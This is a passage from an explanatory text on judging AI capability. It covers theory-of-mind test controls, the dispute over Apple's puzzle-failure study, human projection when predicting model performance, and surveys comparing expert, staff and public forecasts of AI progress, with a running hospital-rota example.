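Another control is a true-belief story, in which the character watches the object being moved. A model that always chooses the place where the object isn't will pass every false-belief story and fail this one. Kosinski used this control in the 2024 version of the research. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that models couldn't have memorized them. To solve a task, a model had to answer both the false-belief story and several true-belief versions correctly. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

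*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used true-belief stories to find out what caused the errors. It tested 17 models on 192 versions of 12 stories. In half the versions the main character saw the move, and in half they didn't. The last sentence also varied, with forms such as "John thinks the book is in the…" and "John goes to get the book from the…". The table shows the results for three sizes of OLMo 2 before any training to follow instructions. OLMo 2's training data is public, and the researchers searched it and found none of the stories.

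| Story | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't see the move, "goes to get" | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Didn't see the move, "thinks" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Saw the move, "goes to get" | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 69% | 19% | 35% |

Someone who tested only the second row would conclude that the largest model understood false beliefs almost perfectly. But the same model got only 35% right when the character had seen the move and the sentence used "thinks". The word apparently made the model favor the place where the object wasn't, because in ordinary English "John thinks the book is in the box" often hints that John is wrong.

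The researchers also tested this explanation inside a version of the 7B model trained to follow instructions. They measured how its internal activity differed between "thinks" and "goes to get", then added that difference to its activity while it read the "goes to get" stories. The model got more false-belief stories right and more true-belief stories wrong, as if the sentence had said "thinks".

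Results for some reasoning models are just as uneven. De Haan and colleagues reproduce benchmark scores for OpenAI's o3-mini, which at its highest effort got 99.5% of false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, did better on true-belief questions (80.5%) than on false-belief ones (38.5%).

Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well whether or not the character saw the move. That standard may be too strict, because adults also found the true-belief stories somewhat harder, and the word "thinks" affects people in a similar way. A fairer standard would require the gap between the two kinds of story to be no larger for models than for people. The models in the study still fail this standard, because their gap was far larger.

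Ullman was therefore right that GPT-3.5's passes were poor evidence of a general ability, but newer models handle most of the changes he made to the tests. Van Duijn and colleagues report that leading models match people on many of these tests but that small changes can still cause errors. It remains unclear whether these errors come from weak reasoning about beliefs, difficulty picturing a scene, or a tendency to answer as if the story were a more familiar one.

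### Apple's puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, fail completely once a puzzle gets complicated enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle, usually with 25 attempts at each size.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 need 255. Claude's accuracy was nearly perfect with 5 disks but collapsed at around 8. As the puzzles became too hard, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental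 barriers to general reasoning.

Another puzzle was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models failed with as few as three pairs, a version that takes 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests for the models' failures. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but replied that their conclusion still held because the models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable.

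Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. They concluded that the original failures had depended on impossible puzzles. But Gemini also easily solved the three-pair puzzle that the original models had failed, so part of the difference must come from the model or some other change in the test.

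Lawsen objected that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they reached the token limit, or stopped early because the answer was getting long. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. Lawsen was right that a model couldn't list the moves for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those with more than 12 disks. But the final list for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and models typically made their first wrong move there after about 40 or 50 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that models never cut their answers short when asked for a complete solution.

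Researchers on both sides ran controls to find the cause:

| Possible cause of the failure | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is too long | Ask for a few moves at a time | Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about 8 disks |
| Random choices of words cause slips | Always use the most probable token | DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, compared with 18% before |
| The model doesn't know the method | Put the method in the prompt | Models failed at about the same size |
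| The model knows the method but can't list every move | Ask for a program that lists them | Several models did very well with 15 disks, in a small number of trials |

The first control counts against Lawsen's explanation, because the models should have succeeded when the answers were short if length was the cause of their failures. The correct programs in the last control have two possible explanations. The models could have understood the puzzle, which is how Lawsen took the result, or they could have reproduced a program from memory, since Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in training data. A puzzle with a newly invented rule would distinguish between these explanations, because no program for it would exist to copy.

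A sudden collapse can also come from occasional mistakes. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve 73% of puzzles that take 31 moves but only 8% of those that take 255. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't prevent this, because the chance of a mistake still grows with the total number of moves. However, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

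The two sides now disagree less about the models than about what counts as reasoning. Lawsen's program test and the Apple experiments are both consistent with models that can state the method but can't carry it out for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying it out as part of reasoning, and compare using a program to using software in an exam on integration. Lawsen compares listing the moves to typing. An evaluator can avoid this dispute by reporting separately whether a model can state the method and whether it can carry it out.

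Later models still fail when such puzzles get large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain size. They took this as a sign of brittle pattern-matching because they assumed that real reasoning would decline gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a sharp drop from small slips alone, so the drop can't show which explanation is right.

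Newer models may do better, and the failures have been a poor guide to what models can do on other tasks. Since 2025, models have solved open mathematics problems and games that require long sequences of actions. These results make a fundamental barrier to general reasoning seem unlikely, though they don't show that a model can list thousands of moves without a mistake.

### Checking passes and failures alike

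In all three disputes, evaluators looked hardest at the results that contradicted their beliefs. Several of those checks found real faults, but checking only one kind of result biases the score even if every correction is right.

Suppose the checking program misread four valid rotas and counted them among the model's 17 failures. Suppose it also missed a rule about leave, and six of the 83 passing rotas broke that rule.

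| Results checked | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Only the failures | 87% |
| Only the passes | 77% |
| Both | 81% |

If an enthusiast checks only the failures, or a skeptic only the passes, any corrections will move the score toward what that person expected. To avoid this, the manager can ask an experienced colleague to check all 100 rotas in random order without seeing the program's verdicts. If that would take too long, the colleague can check all 17 failures and a random 17 of the 83 passes. Each mistake found among the sampled passes then represents about five among all the passes.

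The ward managers' rotas need the same check. The same program recorded 88 passes and 12 failures for them, and it may have misread their rotas too. Correcting only the model's results would make the comparison less fair than leaving both scores uncorrected.

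## Predicting untested tasks from tested ones

The hospital manager has checked every rota and knows that the model gets about 81% of them right. Staff soon want to use it for other work, such as calculating overtime pay, answering questions about leave, and repairing a rota when three nurses call in sick. Nobody has tested it on any of these tasks, so the manager guesses from the rotas, reasoning that a system that can schedule twelve nurses for a week can surely work out their pay.

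People who can do a hard task can nearly always do easier ones of the same kind, so this is usually a safe guess about a new colleague. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) studied what happens when people apply this reasoning to AI. They call it human projection, which means assuming that what is hard, easy or similar for people is so for a model too. It can lead the same person to overrate a model on some tasks and underrate it on others.

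### Easy failures and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux start with a model of how people judge one another. In it, a person's chance of success at a task rises with their ability and falls with the task's difficulty. As tasks get harder, success rates fall more slowly for more able people. Passing a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. Designers of school tests use similar models to estimate pupils' ability.

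When people judge an AI, they have to guess how difficult each task is for it. Dreyfuss and Raux write this guess as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the evaluator doesn't project at all. If it is 1, the evaluator assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people.

Suppose a numerate colleague gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while an innumerate colleague gets 80% and 10%. Suppose also that an AI's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard a question is for humans, so a good model gets 80% of all questions right and a poor one gets 50%. An evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the colleague is numerate, or that the model is good. The table shows what that probability should be after the evaluator sees one answer.

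| Answer | Chance that the colleague is numerate | Chance that the model is good |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 9% | 29% |
| Fails a hard question | 31% | 29% |
| Passes an easy question | 55% | 62% |
| Passes a hard question | 86% | 62% |

An evaluator who judges a language model as they would a human colleague will write it off after one silly mistake and trust it too much after one impressive success. If two people start with the same prior but see different answers, one can therefore become a skeptic and the other an enthusiast.

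### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test whether people project, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly in August 2023, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems, whether people found them easy or hard.

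Another 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. A separate group of 222 made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Both groups earned money for accurate estimates. For every 10-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, predicted success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person.

On average, people predicted that ChatGPT would get 80% of the problems right, which was very close to its actual score. But this average hid two errors. People overrated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underrated it on the hardest, where they expected 65%.

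The slope for ChatGPT may be smaller because people projected only partly or, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest, because they expect machines to be good at mathematics. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people had a slope of −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT.

The researchers also showed each participant one of the agent's answers, then asked about a different, hard problem. People's confidence in ChatGPT rose more after it solved a problem that was hard for humans than after it solved an easy one, and fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. The estimated effects imply a gap of about 13 points between the easy and hard successes, but only about 5 points between the easy and hard failures.

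One possible explanation for this difference is that people were always predicting a hard problem, so they learned more from another hard problem because it was similar. That would make a success on a hard problem look more informative and partly cancel the effect of a failure on an easy one.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its 82% doesn't show what models can do now. The finding is about the people, who relied on how hard questions are for humans even though this barely predicted which answers would be wrong.

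### Giving the AI everything or nothing

Projection can also affect which jobs people give to an AI. Someone who believes in a single scale of ability will expect an AI that beats people at one task to beat them at the other tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a person who projects fully will never settle on using the AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that is the best choice. Such a person may settle on using it for neither, because without using the AI they never see evidence that they have underrated it.

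In an experiment, 117 people had to decide who should solve two kinds of mathematics problem:

| Problems | People's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school level | 78% | 66% |
| High-school level | 23% | 66% |

Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and after each one saw whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. Assigning the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI would produce the most correct answers, 14.4 on average, compared with 13.2 for assigning everything to the AI and 10.1 for assigning everything to people.

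The researchers presented the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and to others as a "black box" with no human features. With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, compared with 15% with the black box. The share making the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

The evidence for the drop in over-adoption is stronger than for better decisions. In an earlier run with 309 people, participants also over-adopted less with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems by school level in the later run. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted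 for this.

### Useless answers that look more or less human

People project human ideas of similarity onto language models, as well as human ideas of difficulty. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, has a stock of answers that it summarized from books and articles and that people then checked. It matches parents' questions to these answers, and when it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

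Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges in which parents rated the two answers equally useless but considered one a more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two failures. Of those who saw the more reasonable failures, 49% chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had used Dewey.

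Earlier research on algorithm aversion found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, and this experiment suggests that the kind of error matters too. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so the parents who left after a strange mistake may have given up a good tool. But Dewey retrieves finished answers. If a chatbot writes its own answers, a strange one could indicate a wider fault.

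A user who knows little about an AI needs a first guess about how well it will do on a task, and how well people would do is a natural one. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that this projection is irrational. The guess is more accurate when the AI's errors closely follow what people find difficult. Learning about each task separately would avoid the errors that projection causes, but it would take longer.

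### When people choose the questions

Benchmarks use the same questions for every model, but in ordinary use people choose what to ask, partly based on what they think the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people form expectations about other questions from the answers they have seen.

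To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. According to a program trained on the judgments, people had a 46% chance of revising their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after seeing a right one.

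The researchers define a model's performance in use as

performance in use = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question, and h(x|f) is the share of questions put to the model that are x. The term t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all questions. On an ordinary benchmark, h(x|f) is the same for every model, but in real use it depends on the model, because people choose what to ask a model based on what they trust it to do.

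A stronger model can therefore perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. Users soon see that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so they ask it 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. Users of the second model see it solve multivariable problems and assume that it can do all mathematics. They ask it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets the single-variable questions wrong, a third of the total.

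With the stronger model, those users got 200 right answers instead of 100, but also 100 wrong ones. They are better off than with the weaker model only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight models in this way, using the trained program to predict what people would expect. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When mistakes mattered so much that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

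That reversal comes from a small difference in how well people anticipated each model's mistakes. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong, and a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm in use.

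Some of the mistakes would have surprised almost anyone. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions players held after they swapped places in a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical question. It also answered an economics question that required a calculation but got a basic sum wrong.

### Newer studies of projection

The best evidence against a strong effect of projection comes from a preregistered experiment with 577 people. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed participants ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

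Bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people bid about the same after errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) as after errors on complex ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones. They also lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least after five errors.

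Anthis and colleagues suggest that a strange pattern of errors may not put people off if they can see it clearly. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, or in reverse, so the errors were grouped at one end of the sequence. A user who sees a model's mistakes one at a time, across unrelated tasks, would find the pattern much harder to spot.

People also project their own preferences onto models. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make choices about risk, patience and generosity, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions also leaned toward their own choices. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate, so even regular users may not know what a model will do in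 a situation they haven't seen.

Overrating an AI may do more damage than underrating it when people work with it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If the worker overrates the AI, a more capable AI can lower total output, because the worker cuts back effort too far on each project. If the worker underrates it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and Qi and Wang did not test them on real workers.

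A model's convincing explanation of one answer is weak evidence about how it will handle the next task, because people often misread how the steps in its reasoning depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read reasoning texts and tried to identify which earlier steps a given step depended on. They were right 29% of the time, and nobody scored above 50%. A scientific background or frequent use of AI made no difference.

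### Does human difficulty predict current models' errors?

How hard people find a math problem predicted almost nothing about whether ChatGPT 3.5 would get it wrong. Difficulty for humans is a better predictor of many newer models' errors, though how well it predicts them varies widely between tasks.

The closest modern comparison, *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), uses 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. These error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy across questions when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. For ChatGPT 3.5 on the school problems, the figure was 0.2%. Part of this gap arises because Park and colleagues averaged over many models, which reduces the effect of chance in any one model's answers.

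Even 27% leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some models with almost the same overall score failed on opposite kinds of question, one on those students found hard and another on those they found easy. An overall score doesn't show these differences in capability profile, meaning a model's success rates on different types of task. The best models have few failures to predict, since Gemini 3 Pro missed only about two of the 339 questions.

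The link was stronger for questions about which of two events best explained what happened in a short story. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested 120 people and eight models on 160 of these questions, and found a correlation of 0.67 between the share of people and the share of models that got each one right. People were right 83% of the time on the questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 48% on those it got wrong. Since guessing would score 50%, some of the questions it got wrong may have had doubtful official answers, which would make people and models appear to share a weakness.

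*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing code. Those trained to reason tended to fail where people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. Models trained mainly for coding or for following instructions showed almost no such pattern. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of text task and language and found a correlation of 0.47 for GPT-5.

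Other studies found little or no link. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared several human measures of difficulty with how difficult the tasks were for models, and found a weak correlation or none on most datasets. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined AI marking of short answers and found that the questions human markers disagreed about were not reliably the ones models marked badly.

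The way researchers measure difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. In the Korean exam, the points that examiners assigned to each question predicted models' accuracy at most about half as well as students' actual error rates did. An evaluator's guess at how hard people would find a task is closer to the examiners' points, so it will probably predict models' accuracy less well than the best correlations suggest.

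A correlation between what people and models find difficult also doesn't show how good a model is. On a set of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier. But *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed. Someone who expected it to fail those puzzles because people did would have badly underrated it.

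Models can also fail at tasks that most people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that required finding words to fit spelling rules. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them over 92% of the time. Puzzle difficulty also matched more closely between models than between any model and people. These two kinds of agreement are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that another model's failures may predict a model's failures better than human difficulty does.

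How hard a task is for people is therefore a reasonable first guess at how hard it is for many current models, and a better guess than it was for ChatGPT 3.5, but it is still too weak a predictor to replace a test.

### Testing each type of task

The hospital manager can treat every guess from one task to another as a hypothesis. Before testing the new jobs, the manager writes down a predicted success rate for each, then tries the model on 40 randomly chosen real cases of each type. Suppose these are the results:

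| Task | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a month's overtime pay | 98% | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Answer a question about leave | 85% | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Repair a rota after three nurses call in sick | 60% | 34 of 40 (85%) |

The manager overrated the model on overtime, which looks like simple arithmetic, and underrated it on emergency repairs, which managers dread. With 40 cases, each result has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 points, so both results are real surprises, but the result for leave questions is not.

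The manager can also use the record to check whether a task's difficulty for people helps predict how well the model will do. The manager's predictions were off by 14 points on average. Using the model's 81% success rate on rotas as the prediction for every task would have reduced the average error to 4 points. Three tasks are too few to be sure, but if using 81% continues to be more accurate, the manager should stop basing predictions on how hard the work seems.

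The record has to include the predictions that came true, because a list of surprises alone would be a selected sample and would make the model look more erratic than it is. The record also has to be written, because memory can't replace it. The developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI had saved them, even though they had logged their hours.

Feedback of this kind changes people's expectations. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how another person or an AI had done on the same sets. Without feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions per set, and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic. People who saw the true scores made most of their adjustments within the first four to six sets. But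 even after 16 sets, they rated accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

The manager also needs to know what staff ask the model, because staff will use it for things nobody planned. Suppose that after a month, 80% of requests are of types the manager has tested, with an average success rate of 85%, and the other 20% are of untested types. Overall success could be anywhere from 68%, if the model fails all the untested requests, to 88%, if it gets them all right. Checking the model's answers to a random sample of the untested requests would narrow that range and show which new types need their own test.

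Until then, someone should check the model's work on those requests, even if they look easy. When the hospital switches to a new version of the model, the manager should test it again on every type of task, because an upgrade that improves the rotas may not improve the overtime calculations.

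## Weighing experts who disagree

The hospital manager can test how well today's model handles rotas and overtime, but not whether to sign a five-year contract for scheduling software that a better model might make useless in two years. The manager asks two experts. One says the model can't really plan and progress is slowing. The other says it already plans better than most managers and will run the wards by 2030.

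Before deciding whom to believe, the manager needs to find out what the experts disagree about.

| They differ over | Example | How to make progress |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether the model gets at least 80% of the hospital's rotas right | Run the test |
| Definitions | Whether producing valid rotas by an unfamiliar method counts as planning | Ask both to describe what the model does without using the word "plan" |
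| Forecasts | Whether a model will staff a ward unaided by 2030 | Ask for dated predictions, and check how earlier ones turned out |

If the experts expect the same test results now and in 2030 but still argue about whether the model plans, their dispute doesn't affect the contract.

### What researchers mean by "understand"

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that 480 people in natural language processing (NLP) completed in May and June 2022. The published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who met that standard. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense.

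This split may reflect disagreement about the word "understand" as much as disagreement about models. The researchers deliberately left the word undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use it. The statement was also about what some model could do in principle, so a person could agree with it and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other kinds of data.

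Agreement was 58% among men and 37% among women, and 61% among researchers in the United States and 31% among those in Europe. The survey can't explain these gaps, but they make the overall figure depend on who answered. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. If their share of respondents had matched their share of members, agreement would have been roughly 45%, assuming that the other respondents were typical of researchers elsewhere.

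The researchers also asked people to predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. For the one about understanding, the average prediction was 49%, almost exactly right. But people predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, and only 17% did. The most confident respondents made the largest errors on average, though not by much. So an expert who says "most of my colleagues think so" may be badly wrong about what those colleagues think.

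Some of the survey's questions will eventually have clear answers. For example, 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from modern linguistics or cognitive science, a prediction anyone can check that year. But people can't settle whether a model "understands" until they agree on what the word means.

### Why people who build AI may rate it higher

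Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers in fields from NLP to neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought future systems built on similar technology would be.

Respondents largely agreed on what intelligence requires. More than 80% chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning from a list of ten criteria, and the choices varied little between fields or career stages. So different criteria don't explain most of the disagreement, though people may have meant different things by words like "reasoning".

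For each of those three criteria, 54% to 59% of respondents said that current systems lacked it. These figures are less precise than they look, because respondents who left a box blank did not necessarily think the systems had that quality. Only 53% marked embodiment, meaning a physical presence, as lacking, although a chatbot plainly has no body. Højer and colleagues note that only about a third of respondents said that current systems lacked understanding, and take this as a sign that opinion had shifted since the even split of 2022. Because of the blank boxes, this is weak evidence of a shift.

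The 16% of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call current systems intelligent. The association was modest, at 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Researchers who study how technology and society interact were more likely to disagree strongly, with an association of 0.25. Each result has at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | People who build AI | People who study its social effects | Evidence that would support it |
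|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | They want their work to have succeeded | Their warnings get more attention if AI is overrated | Opinions change when accuracy earns money |
| Selection | They chose the work because they already believed in it | They chose the work because they already had doubts | Opinions differed before people entered the field |
| Information | They know the best systems well | They see more of the failures | One group predicts new test results better |

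Højer and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Respondents who gave "AI" as their main field were no more impressed by current systems than other respondents were, and about 73% of them disagreed that those systems were intelligent. This is some evidence that familiarity with AI doesn't by itself make people believe in it, but the group also includes researchers who don't work on language models.

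Opinions also differed by career stage. About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that current systems were intelligent, while about 56% of students agreed. Students may have used the systems more, or senior researchers may have remembered earlier waves of hype. The background questions covered field, job, region and gender, but not which models people had used. The answers are about the systems of late 2024.

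### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and, through a polling company, to 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about the future. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

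They also reported different experiences with AI. Of the US adults who used it at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Staff may have better information, because they work with AI all day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But the developers in METR's first trial also used AI at work, and they misjudged how much time it saved them.

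Motivation and selection are equally plausible explanations. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic. The company, which also published the surveys, benefits if investors and customers expect rapid progress. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a public company worth $1 trillion. An employee could hold an accurate belief for all of these reasons at once, so the incentives don't show that the belief is wrong.

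The number of employees surveyed doesn't help much either. If the 1,334 were a random sample of a larger workforce, the 91% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. That would be a precise measure of what the staff believe, but they share an employer, a set of tools and much of their information, so if one of these misleads them, it misleads most of them.

A Korean summary of the full report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes some differences between the surveys. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question. The analysis left out these answers; including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know". The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. When the polling company repeated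 the survey in September, the public figure rose from 39% to 44%.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that staff and the public have similar ideas about how automation affects jobs but differ over how much AI will be able to do.

Another panel answered a harder question than Anthropic's staff did, which may explain why the two seem to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters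 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and still be worse than a good accountant at accounting, so someone could agree with both Anthropic's staff and the panel. Even the institute's post describes its milestone in two ways, since a footnote refers to beating the top human performance on most non-physical work. Anyone who quotes the 2050 date should also say how the milestone is defined.

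### Who was wrong about AI progress

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
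|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
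| AI researchers: when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last prediction is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It was about 28 years too late. Todd did badly on this question too, giving AI only a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who got it right. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

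Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often picked a number halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a low score is doubling at a steady pace, the step from 10% to 20% takes no longer than the step from 2% to 4%, so someone who expects a gain of two points each time will make forecasts that are far too low.

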